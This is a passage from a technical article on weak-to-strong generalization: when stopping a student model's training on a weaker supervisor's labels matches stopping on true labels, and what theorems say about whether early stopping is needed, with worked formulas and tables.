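Burns and colleagues found that students agreed less with their supervisor as they grew larger on language tasks, chess and reward modelling, even though larger models have more capacity to imitate it. On the language tasks, the fall was especially clear on questions that the supervisor got wrong. The researchers suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with the limited data of fine-tuning.

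This is compatible with their finding that larger students lose more accuracy late in training, because a larger student has more correct answers to lose. Suppose a large student's $e$ falls from 0.60 to 0.45 while a small student's falls from 0.30 to 0.28. The large student still ends up copying fewer errors than the small one, but it has lost far more correct answers since its peak.

The confidence objective reduced agreement further, mainly by reducing the copying of errors. In a handful of cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy. Subtracting the two formulas shows what that means on two-way questions:

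$$G - A = (1-w)(1-2e).$$

Agreement is lower than accuracy only when $e$ is above one half, so those students were correcting most of their supervisors' mistakes.

Burns and colleagues warn that the trend with size may not hold when people supervise more capable systems. Their student models had no special reason to be good at predicting a small language model's answers. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, because they learn from so much human writing. They could therefore imitate a human supervisor's errors easily, in which case today's experiments would make weak supervision look more effective than it will be.

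To test an extreme version of this, they made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence objective, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed some improvement. No real overseer would write the weak label into the question, so this result shows how bad the problem can get but doesn't predict its likely size.

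Human errors seem to have a structure that a student could learn. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) argues that on complex writing tasks, language models and people short of time tend to make systematic mistakes, which arise from faulty reasoning or social bias. AI supervisors may not avoid the problem either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* studied 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a student will more often share its supervisor's errors before training begins, so it could correct fewer of them.

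## When is stopping on weak labels as good as stopping on true labels?

The two stopping rules select equally accurate checkpoints when the supervisor's errors are purely random, meaning that every question is equally likely to get a wrong label and every wrong answer is equally likely to appear. Checkpoints then rank in the same order on weak labels as on true labels, if the validation set is large enough. Toner and Storkey (2024) proved this in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* and found that stopping on noisy labels also worked well with several less random kinds of error. The proof does not cover a supervisor that is wrong on the same questions every time, as a model usually is.

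This question comes from ordinary machine learning, where labels from crowdworkers or web pages often contain mistakes. According to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), a noisy validation set is typically the only option in practice, because making a clean one takes manual work.

### Random errors preserve the ranking

Take questions with two possible answers, and suppose that chance flips each true label with the same probability $\eta$. A checkpoint agrees with the weak label if it is right and the label did not flip, or if it is wrong and the label did flip. With accuracy $A$, its agreement is therefore

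$$G = A(1-\eta) + (1-A)\,\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)A.$$

If fewer than half of the labels flip, $G$ increases linearly with $A$, so the checkpoint with the highest agreement is also the most accurate. This holds even if the student has memorised the wrong labels in its training set, because the flips in the held-out set are independent of those in the training set.

With $k$ possible answers, a wrong student agrees with a wrong label only if both give the same wrong answer, which has probability $\eta/(k-1)$. Toner and Storkey state the result in terms of error rates. If $R$ is the error rate on true labels and $R^{\eta}$ the error rate on noisy ones,

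$$R^{\eta} = \left(1 - \frac{k\eta}{k-1}\right)R + \eta.$$

The factor in brackets is the slope. It stays positive until $\eta$ reaches $(k-1)/k$, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. When Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with random errors in 36% of the labels, its accuracies after each epoch fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

In the earlier example of two checkpoints with accuracies of 78% and 72.5%, the type of supervisor error determines which checkpoint weak-label stopping keeps. If 30% of the supervisor's labels were flipped at random, the checkpoints would agree with the supervisor on 61.2% and 59.0% of questions, and weak-label stopping would keep the more accurate one. With the structured errors in that example, agreement was 78% and 90.5%, and weak-label stopping kept the less accurate one.

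### The cost in validation data

Random errors in the weak labels shrink the measured differences between checkpoints. In the example, a difference of 5.5 points on true labels becomes 2.2 points on weak labels, because the slope is 0.4. If the checkpoints give different answers on 15% of 1,000 validation questions, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points under either set of labels. Choosing a checkpoint on true labels would then almost never give the wrong one, while choosing on weak labels would do so about 4% of the time.

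Matching the reliability of true labels takes roughly $1/\text{slope}^2$ times as many weakly labeled examples. That is about 6 times as many in this case, and about 3 times for ten classes with 40% errors, where the slope is 0.556.

In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a small network on MNIST with random label errors for 200 epochs. They recorded how many points of true accuracy each stopping rule lost relative to the best epoch, averaged over ten runs. The second and third columns below come from the formula.

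| Wrong labels | Slope | Validation examples needed, relative to true labels | Loss with 500 noisy examples | Loss with 1,000 | Loss with 5,000 | Loss at final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 1.7 times | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 12.0 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 3.2 times | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30.8 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 9 times | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 52.0 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 81 times | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 66.3 |

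The size of the validation set hardly mattered until 80% of the labels were wrong. The accuracy curves in these runs have a tall peak, so even a noisy measurement is enough to find it. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, since the best epoch's score is partly luck. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) found that larger noisy validation sets make checkpoint selection more precise.

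One theoretical guarantee for small noisy validation sets gives only limited support for using them in early stopping. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) show that with 1,000 noisy examples, there is at least a 99% chance that a classifier's measured accuracy overstates its accuracy on unlimited noisy data by no more than 4.8 points, and they conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable. With two classes and 30% of labels flipped at random, however, a 4.8-point difference in accuracy on noisy labels corresponds to a 12-point difference on true labels. The guarantee also applies to one classifier chosen in advance, so it doesn't directly cover early stopping, which picks the highest-scoring classifier among many.

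How the researcher draws the validation set matters too. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) found that a randomly drawn noisy set worked better than sets filtered to remove examples that looked mislabelled. The paper compared these sets for correcting training labels, so its result is only indirect evidence about early stopping.

### When some errors are more likely than others

Toner and Storkey also prove that random errors of this kind are the only kind for which noisy labels pick the most accurate checkpoint whatever the data and the checkpoints. With other kinds of error, whether noisy labels pick the most accurate checkpoint depends on which checkpoints the training run produces.

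They then consider a broader condition. Errors are *class-preserving* if, for every input, the most likely noisy label is the same as the most likely true label. Some photographs of wolves may carry the label "dog", for instance, as long as "wolf" remains the more likely label for each of them. In symbols, for every input $x$,

$$\arg\max_i \; \tilde{p}(\tilde{y}=i \mid x) = \arg\max_i \; p(y=i \mid x),$$

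where $y$ is the true label and $\tilde{y}$ the noisy one.

Under this condition, a classifier with the highest possible accuracy on true labels also has the highest possible accuracy on noisy ones. Chen and colleagues had already proved a similar result for errors that depend only on the true class. If a checkpoint were perfect, we could therefore find it by choosing the one with the highest accuracy on a large enough noisy validation set. But real training runs seldom contain a perfect checkpoint, and the condition does not ensure that accuracy on noisy labels ranks imperfect checkpoints correctly.

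An invented example shows how the ranking can fail. Half of the questions have the true answer "yes", and the supervisor labels all of these correctly. The other half have the true answer "no", and the supervisor mislabels a random 40% of them as "yes". These errors are class-preserving because "no" is still the more likely label for questions whose true answer is "no".

| Checkpoint | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" | Accuracy | Agreement with supervisor |
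|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 90% | 85% | 69% |
| Second | 90% | 60% | 75% | 71% |

Stopping on weak labels keeps the second checkpoint, which is 10 points less accurate. One extra correct "yes" raises agreement with the weak labels as much as five extra correct "no" answers, so a student can raise its agreement by answering "yes" too often.

For label errors that depend only on the true class, Toner and Storkey derive a loose limit on how much accuracy is lost by choosing a checkpoint on noisy labels. If 40% of each class's labels move to one particular wrong class and the best accuracy on noisy labels is 50%, the chosen checkpoint could be up to 33 percentage points less accurate than the best one.

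Another of their results covers error rates that vary from question to question. For two classes, it can be written as

$$G = \eta + (1-2\eta)A - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{student correct},\ \text{error rate}),$$

where $\eta$ is now the average error rate. The covariance is negative when the student tends to be right where the labels are reliable and wrong where they are not. If it is zero for every checkpoint, the ranking is the same as for purely random errors. Toner and Storkey doubted that this would hold in practice, since the student trains on labels with the same pattern of errors.

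### Experiments went better than the theory predicted

Given these results, Toner and Storkey expected noisy labels to be a poor guide to when to stop, except when the errors were purely random. They tested this on ten image datasets with artificial label errors, training with six loss functions (the formulas that training tries to minimise) on each, for 60 combinations. Training stopped after ten epochs without improvement, or at a limit of 100 to 150 epochs. The table shows accuracy on true labels, averaged over three runs, for eight of the datasets with cross-entropy, the standard loss function.

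| Dataset | Type of error | Stopping on noisy labels | Stopping on true labels | No early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random, 80% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Random, 60% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Random, 60% | 59.5% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| MNIST | Confusions within groups of digits | 95.3% | 95.3% | 83.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Confusions between similar items | 72.8% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
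| CIFAR-10 | Confusions between similar classes | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| MNIST | Different confusions for two halves of each class | 97.4% | 97.5% | 92.8% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | Some labels replaced by a weak classifier's answers | 91.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |

Toner and Storkey report that stopping on noisy labels matched or beat stopping on true labels in 93% of the 60 combinations. They counted a match whenever the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlapped, which is a generous test with only three runs. By a stricter count of their figures, stopping on noisy labels was better than stopping on true labels, or at most one point worse, in 49 of the 60.

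The largest loss in the table, 4.2 points on CIFAR-10, occurred with random errors. The theorem rules out such a loss with unlimited validation data, so it probably comes from the finite validation set or differences between training runs. On CIFAR-10 with confusions between similar classes, both stopping rules did worse than no early stopping, which suggests that waiting only ten epochs for an improvement ended training too soon.

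Baygorrea and Gomes later found a similar pattern when a fixed share of each class was mislabeled as the next class. Stopping on 1,000 noisy validation examples lost an average of 0.7 points on MNIST and 2.0 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with about 18 and 20 points at the final epoch.

Toner and Storkey offer a partial explanation. Accuracy on noisy labels can mislead when two checkpoints make the same number of mistakes but of different kinds. Suppose that for every image, the noisy label is the correct class with probability 60%, a common wrong class with probability 35% and a rare wrong class with probability 5%. Two classifiers that are both right 60% of the time would score 50% on noisy labels if all their mistakes were the common wrong class, but only 38% if all were the rare one. Early stopping on noisy labels would go wrong if training replaced rare mistakes with common ones.

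Toner and Storkey prove that accuracy on both sets of labels peaks at exactly the same epoch if all kinds of mistake are rarest at the same epoch. In their networks, the different kinds of mistake rose and fell together. On a three-digit version of MNIST, the two kinds were rarest at epochs 5 and 6, so accuracy on both sets of labels peaked at about the same time.

This behaviour is specific to how their networks learned. They also fitted decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no tests, to an artificial dataset where about 42% of labels had been moved to a neighbouring class. Choosing the tree's depth by accuracy on the noisy labels lowered its true accuracy by 18 points. A neural network on the same data lost very little true accuracy.

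Class preservation turned out to matter. For random errors on Fashion-MNIST and confusions on MNIST, stopping on weak labels gave nearly the same results as stopping on true labels until the error rate became high enough to break class preservation. The results diverged as soon as that happened.

### Why a model supervisor is different

In all of these experiments, chance determines which individual examples get a wrong label. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this is not true of labels from a weaker model. The model's answer is a fixed function of the question, so its probability of error on any given question is either 0 or 1. On the questions it gets wrong, the most likely weak label is the wrong one, so the errors are not class-preserving.

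For two classes, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires noisy labels to be informative about the true label at every input, so a low average error rate is not enough. A supervisor that is right on 90% of questions and consistently wrong on the other 10% fails this requirement on that 10%.

Sampling several answers from a language model adds some randomness, but the errors may still fall on the same examples. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found that errors generated with a language model repeatedly affected the same examples, while uniform random errors were not concentrated on particular ones.

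The covariance formula also holds for error rates of 0 and 1, so it shows how consistent errors affect the two checkpoints from the earlier example.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Agreement if errors were random | Added by the covariance | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 78% | 61.2% | 16.8 points | 78% |
| Later | 72.5% | 59.0% | 31.5 points | 90.5% |

The later checkpoint is wrong mostly where the supervisor is wrong, and this overlap raises its agreement with the weak labels by more than its lower accuracy reduces it. The overlap adds $2w(1-w)(c-e)$ to the agreement, where $w$ is the supervisor's accuracy, and $c$ and $e$ are the student's accuracy on the questions the supervisor gets right and wrong, respectively. If the supervisor's errors were random, $c$ and $e$ would be equal on held-out questions apart from sampling error. Weak-label stopping fails when $c-e$ grows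 fast enough during training to outweigh the student's loss of accuracy.

Consistent errors are not always a problem, however. If a supervisor's mistakes followed a fixed but meaningless pattern, such as a complicated function of the letters in the question, a student could not predict them on new questions, so they would affect early stopping the same way random flips do.

Toner and Storkey came closest to testing a model supervisor in their EMNIST experiment. They trained a simple classifier that was right only 28% of the time and replaced a random selection of true labels with its answers. EMNIST was the only one of the ten datasets where noisy labels gave a worse result than true labels with all six loss functions. The gap was less than one point in three cases, about 2.5 points in two, and 21 points in one. The 21-point gap came with a very large spread between runs, and may be due more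 to stopping too early than to the type of error. Unlike an ordinary weak supervisor, this method left some labels correct on the kinds of image that the classifier got wrong, because it replaced only a random selection of labels.

### What a stopping gap reveals about the supervisor's errors

With enough validation data, purely random errors in the weak labels should produce no stopping gap. A clear gap is therefore evidence that the errors are structured. They may depend on the details of each question, or only on the true answer, as when the supervisor labels too many questions "yes".

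Before drawing this conclusion, a researcher has to rule out two other causes of the gap. A small weak validation set can create a gap even when the label errors are random. With 500 examples on MNIST, the loss was 3.8 points. Choosing and scoring the best checkpoint on the same true labels also inflates the gap. This probably inflated the gap that Burns and colleagues found, but their gap also grew with the difference in model size, which still points to structured errors.

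Structured errors can also leave no gap between stopping on weak labels and stopping on true labels, so the absence of a gap doesn't show that the errors are random. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared random errors with errors based on a model's predictions. For the second type, they selected images largely at random and drew each wrong label from the wrong answers that a trained classifier ranked as most likely. The table shows the true accuracy of ordinary training on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images with nine classes.

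| Type of error | Best checkpoint | Checkpoint chosen on noisy labels | Last few epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| Random, 50% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Model-based, 20% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| Model-based, 50% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |

At 50%, the model-based errors lowered the best accuracy by 17 points compared with random errors, but noisy labels still found a checkpoint within 0.3 points of the best. The student was worse throughout training, so there was no much better checkpoint to miss. With 20% random errors, by contrast, noisy labels lost 3 points, although this varied a lot between the three runs. (The third row cannot be exactly right, since no checkpoint can beat the best one, so very small differences in these results mean little.)

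With the same weak labels, the gap can also depend on how the student learns. One test used BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, with model-based errors in 50% of the labels. Ordinary training lost nothing by stopping on these noisy labels, while T-Revision, a method that estimates how often each class is mistaken for another, lost 17 points.

Burns and colleagues found small stopping gaps when the supervisor and student were similar in size. Those students usually kept improving until the end of training, so the small gaps likewise do not show that their supervisors made random errors.

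## When does theory say that a student must stop early at all?

A student must stop early to beat its supervisor if it can copy all of the supervisor's errors and has enough weak labels to do so, because full training would then make it match the supervisor. Stopping early works only if the student learns the errors more slowly than the truth. If something other than training time keeps the student from copying the errors, it can beat its supervisor even after full training, although an earlier checkpoint may still be better.

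### A model with two components

Suppose a grader should score essays on quality alone, but the supervisor also rewards length. The correct weights on quality and length are (1, 0), and the supervisor's are (1, 0.5). Quality and length are uncorrelated and measured on the same scale, so the squared error of a set of weights is the sum of the squared differences from the correct weights. The supervisor's squared error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

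The student starts at (0, 0) and trains on an unlimited supply of essays that the supervisor has scored. Under squared loss, each weight moves toward the supervisor's value at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. Let the student learn quality at rate 1 and length at rate 0.05. After time $t$, its weights are $1-e^{-t}$ and $0.5\,(1-e^{-0.05t})$, which gives

$$\text{true error} = e^{-2t} + 0.25\,(1-e^{-0.05t})^2,$$

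$$\text{loss on fresh weak labels} = e^{-2t} + 0.25\,e^{-0.1t}.$$

| Time | Weight on quality | Weight on length | True error | Loss on fresh weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.136 | 0.362 |
| 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.039 | 0.092 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.001 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

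The true error reaches its minimum of about 0.007 near $t = 3.2$, when the student has learned almost all of the weight on quality and little of the weight on length. It then rises back to 0.25, the supervisor's error. The loss on fresh weak labels never stops falling, so early stopping on weak labels never ends training. With enough training, the student loses its whole advantage over the supervisor.

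The exact stopping time matters little here, since any stop between $t = 2$ and $t = 10$ keeps the true error below 0.04. The difference in how fast the student learns the two weights matters much more. If it learned both at the same rate, its lowest error would be 0.2. If it learned length at least twice as fast as quality, its error would never fall below 0.25, and early stopping would be useless.

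### Theorems in which the whole gain comes from stopping

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a richer version of this situation. A random feature network is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Training only adjusts how the network combines the first layer's outputs. The teacher is a narrow network of this kind that fits the truth as well as its width allows, so all of its error comes from having too few units. The student is much wider and trains on unlimited labels from the teacher.

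An infinitely wide student can represent everything that the teacher computes. If it trains forever, it reproduces the teacher exactly, so it can improve on the teacher only if training stops early. Before it matches the teacher, the student learns some patterns quickly and others slowly, as with quality and length in the essay example.

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) derive formulas for the student's error at every stopping time. The error has two parts. One falls as the student learns the target, and the other rises as the student picks up quirks that depend on the teacher's particular random features. With the size of the target set to 1, the total error starts at 1 and ends at the teacher's error.

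Their formulas also imply a limit on how much early stopping can help. Suppose the target consists of a single pattern and the teacher's error is $L$. Averaged over its random features, the teacher gives this pattern a weight of $1-L$ instead of 1. That shortfall contributes $L^2$ to the error, and the student cannot correct it because it trains only on the teacher's labels. The remaining $L - L^2$ comes from the quirks, which the student can largely avoid learning by stopping at the right time. If the teacher's error is 0.10, the student's can fall to around 0.01 at best.

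The lower limit of $L^2$ applies to every target in these networks, and Medvedev and colleagues had already proved a version of it. The essay student's error is 0.007, below the 0.0625 that $L^2$ would give. This is possible because its supervisor weights quality exactly right, which a network with too few units cannot do.

The best stopping time depends on the target. Oliveira and Paquette measure the complexity of a pattern by its degree, like the degree of a polynomial. With $d$-dimensional inputs, learning a pattern of degree $k$ takes time of order $d^{k+1}$. In 100 dimensions, a pattern of degree four takes about 10,000 times as long as one of degree two. A teacher with $d^{\alpha}$ units makes most of its errors on patterns of degree near $\alpha$, so the student should stop after it has learned the target and before it reaches those patterns. If the teacher is wide enough to learn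 the whole target, stopping anywhere in that window gives a large improvement when $d$ is large.

A target with several patterns can make this timing difficult. In one example, the teacher has $d^5$ units and the target is almost entirely of degree two, with a trace of degree four. By the time the student has learned the trace, it has also copied the teacher's degree-four errors. Its best possible error shrinks like $d^{-5}$ as the dimension $d$ grows, although the general limit would allow $d^{-6}$. In another example, the teacher has only $d^3$ units and cannot learn the degree-four part at all, and no stopping time improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor.

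These results assume that the networks behave as if their features were Gaussian, which Oliveira and Paquette have not proved. Their simulations agree closely with the formulas. But even if the formulas are exact, an overseer could not calculate the best time to stop without knowing which patterns make up the target.

### Students that cannot copy every error

If the essay student had no way of measuring length, it would end at (1, 0) with no error, and nobody would have to stop it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a theorem. They define the *misfit* as the mean squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's, and prove that

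$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the weak labels. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The answers are numbers, and squared difference measures the error.
- The functions that the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that it can also learn any weighted average of two of them. This holds if training changes only a linear last layer.
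- The truth is one of those functions.
- The student finds the function that best fits an unlimited supply of weak labels.

The proof is short. Write $f$ for the truth, $g$ for the supervisor and $s$ for the student, and let $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ be the average product of two functions over all questions. Then

$$\lVert g-f\rVert^2 = \lVert g-s\rVert^2 + \lVert s-f\rVert^2 + 2\langle g-s,\; s-f\rangle.$$

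The left side is the supervisor's error, and the first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error. Since $s$ is the closest available function to $g$, a small move from $s$ toward $f$ cannot get closer to $g$. The last term is therefore zero or positive, and dropping it gives the theorem. For a student that is linear in its features, the last term is zero, so the gain equals the misfit.

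The guarantee covers only a fully trained student. Before training is complete, the misfit is a poor guide to the gain. In the essay example, the misfit (the loss on fresh weak labels) falls steadily from 1.25 to 0. The gain over the supervisor rises from −0.75 to 0.243 and then drops to 0, so an overseer who tracked the misfit would see no sign of the peak.

Under the theorem, a restriction on the student can guarantee some gain at the end of training, but stopping earlier can still give a much larger gain. Suppose the supervisor also rewards neat handwriting with a weight of 0.5, and the student can see length but not handwriting. The supervisor's error is now 0.5. The fully trained student has an error of 0.25, so its gain equals its misfit, as the theorem requires. At $t = 3.2$, however, its error was still only 0.007.

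Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for limited data and for a true function that the student can approximate closely but not represent exactly. This version has extra error terms, which can matter in practice. In one experiment, they trained eight students, each on a different supervisor's labels, to predict the fat solubility of molecules in the Lipop dataset. In all eight cases, the student's error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit, by about 0.04 to 0.17, with student errors between 1.07 and 1.24. The student with the lowest value of supervisor error minus misfit was still the best of the eight, but computing that value requires the supervisor's true error and therefore some true labels.

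The misfit is much less informative if the student cannot represent the truth. For a fully trained student that is linear in its features, Li and Cai show that the gain equals the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express, minus the error the student would have after training on true labels. The misfit does not separate these two quantities. Li and Cai give an example of two situations that an overseer could not tell apart, where the misfit is 1 in both but the student beats its supervisor in only one.

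A ridge penalty, which penalizes large weights, can also replace early stopping. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, apply one to both networks and find cases where the student's error shrinks faster than the teacher's as the amount of data grows. This cannot happen if the teacher's penalty and size are optimal.

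In the essay example, a student trained fully with a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$ ends with weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on quality and $0.5 \times 0.05/(0.05+\lambda)$ on length. At $\lambda = 0.15$, these are 0.87 and 0.125, which gives an error of about 0.03. But the loss on fresh weak labels is lowest with no penalty, so an overseer without true labels would have the same problem choosing $\lambda$ as choosing the stopping time.

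### Students with few weak labels

The theorems on random feature networks assume that the student has unlimited weak labels. With a limited number, the student may be unable to learn all of its supervisor's errors, even in principle.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* studies artificial images that contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with random noise. The supervisor can use only the easy signals, so it guesses on images that have only hard ones. It correctly labels the images with both, and the student can learn the hard signals from those. In simulations with a supervisor that was right 85.1% of the time, the outcome depended on how many images it labelled:

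| Weakly labelled images | What happened to the student's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| 75 | Stayed close to the supervisor's, even after the student fitted every weak label |
| 2,000 | Rose above the supervisor's and remained there at the end of training |
| 20,000 | Became nearly perfect early, then fell with further training |

Early stopping is necessary only in the last case. With 2,000 images, the student fits the wrong labels largely by memorising the noise in individual images, which has little effect on its predictions for new images. With 20,000, the signals that many images share dominate learning. The student can then fit the wrong labels only by unlearning some of what it has learned about the hard signals.

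A test with modified images of handwritten digits gave a similar but much weaker pattern. After 300 epochs, students trained on 500 weak labels were 1.4 points less accurate than their supervisor. Students beat the supervisor by 2.4 points with 1,000 labels, 2.0 with 1,500, and about 0.7 with 2,000 or 2,500. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the students' accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across runs, so the decline after 1,000 labels could be chance.

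*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies training without early stopping or penalties. In its first setting, the teacher and student are linear models of the same size, and both train until they fit their data perfectly. If the student has at least as many weak labels as parameters, it reproduces the teacher exactly and so does no better. With fewer labels, many solutions fit, and the student learns the one with the smallest weights, which keeps only part of what the teacher learned.

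With 1,000 parameters and 300 weak labels, for instance, the student keeps about 30% of the teacher's solution, averaged over all directions. It keeps more in the directions where the inputs vary most, which helps if the truth is concentrated in those directions and the teacher's errors are not. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the student loses truth and error in the same proportion and cannot beat the teacher. Too few labels can make the student worse than the teacher, because it loses too much of the truth.

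The second setting uses a linear version of the random feature networks that Medvedev and colleagues studied. Here, a fully trained student can gain from either few weak labels or few features of its own. If both numbers exceed the input dimension, the student again becomes an exact copy of the teacher. The paper also cites experiments on language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), where the student's advantage eventually shrank toward zero as more teacher-labelled examples were added. This is some evidence that the effect is not confined to linear models.

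### Large image networks and random labels

The strongest evidence against early stopping comes from Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, using 2,800 correctly labelled images of each. They added 1,400 images of automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. During training, they measured the error on 2,000 new cat and dog images and the share of automobiles whose random labels the network had not yet memorised.

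Smaller or shallower networks, and those with fixed features, got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the random labels on the automobile images. Larger and deeper networks hardly got worse, and they were most accurate on new images of cats and dogs after they had memorised every automobile label. The pattern held for several architectures and training methods, and also when the random labels were on images of cats and dogs instead of automobiles.

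Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then analyse a model in which this can happen. It is a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training examples. One part of the kernel, of strength $\mu_1$, learns the rule that the examples share. The other part, of strength $\mu_\star$, lets the model adjust its answer on individual training examples with little effect elsewhere. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, early stopping helps exactly when

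$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

The right side is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.44 at 50%. There are three regimes:

- **Above the threshold**, the model has to distort the shared rule to fit the random labels. Its error on new inputs falls and then rises, so it should stop early.
- **Below the threshold**, its error falls until it has fitted every label, but its final error is higher than that of a kernel at the threshold.
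- **At the threshold**, the fully trained model has a lower error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time.

The threshold does not depend on the number of training examples, but the benefit of stopping does. That benefit can be small. For one kernel, stopping helps only when more than about 26% of the labels are random, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's contours of the benefit range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Above the threshold, a well-chosen ridge penalty does better than any stopping time.

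The kernel analysis does not explain how deep networks come to behave this way, and the behaviour may not be general. In Ma and colleagues' tests on tissue images, accuracy fell well below its peak by the end of training even when the errors were random.

The random labels on the automobiles follow no pattern that a network could learn, unlike many of a supervisor's mistakes. The experiment shows that large networks can memorise wrong labels with little loss of accuracy, but it does not test whether they can learn predictable errors without losing accuracy.

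### Why the theories disagree

The results are compatible because they differ in what prevents the student from copying its supervisor's errors.

| Result | Errors in the labels | What prevents copying | Does a gain require early stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev and colleagues; Oliveira and Paquette | Predictable | Only limited training time | Yes |
| *From Linear to Nonlinear*, 20,000 images | Predictable | Only limited training time | Yes, in simulations |
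| *From Linear to Nonlinear*, 2,000 images | Predictable | Few weak labels | No |
| *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Predictable | Few weak labels or few student features | No |
| Charikar and colleagues | Any | Limits on what the student can represent | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Predictable | Ridge penalty | No |
| Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, large networks | Random | No pattern to copy | Not applicable: stopping hardly changes accuracy |

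None of these theorems covers ordinary fine-tuning of a large language model. Fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, so the student's possible functions do not form the convex set that Charikar and colleagues need. Most of the results also concern squared error, whereas PGR in the language experiments is based on accuracy. A student's squared error can rise without changing any of its yes-or-no answers.

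Which case comes closest may depend on how long the student trains. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than the model has parameters, which suggests that even a fully trained student might not copy every error. But during the first epoch, each update follows the loss on fresh weak labels, as in the random feature theorems. Burns and colleagues saw large students lose accuracy within that epoch, which fits the theories in which a student learns the truth faster than its supervisor's errors.

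## What does the gap tell a researcher, and what does it not?

Ground-truth stopping shows how accurate the student would have been if training had stopped at the best moment. No stopping rule can do better on that run, so only different training could close the remaining gap to the strong ceiling. In the 2023 experiments, stopping at the wrong time usually accounted for the smaller part of the student's shortfall from that ceiling.

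### Splitting the shortfall

Every stopping rule returns one checkpoint from the run, and no checkpoint is more accurate than the one at $t_A$. The PGR at $t_A$ is therefore an upper bound for all stopping rules, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The shortfall of a student chosen on weak labels splits into the stopping gap and a remainder:

$$1-\text{PGR}(t_G) \;=\; \underbrace{\text{PGR}(t_A)-\text{PGR}(t_G)}_{\text{stopping gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{1-\text{PGR}(t_A)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

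In the opening example, the supervisor had 60% accuracy and the ceiling was 80%. Weak-label stopping kept a checkpoint with 66% accuracy, while the best one had 68%. The kept checkpoint is 70 PGR points below the ceiling. A better stopping rule could recover at most 10 of those points, leaving 60 that no rule could recover. The final checkpoint, at 65%, is 75 points below the ceiling, so weak-label stopping recovers 5 points without any true labels.

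The split helps a researcher decide what to work on. Here, a perfect stopping rule would add 2 points of accuracy, while better training could add up to 12 more. A researcher who saw only that the student had declined late in training might have spent months on stopping rules.

### How the confidence loss works

Burns and colleagues took the stopping gap on language tasks as a sign that better early stopping or regularisation could help. Their most successful method on these tasks was the auxiliary confidence loss, which changes what the student trains on:

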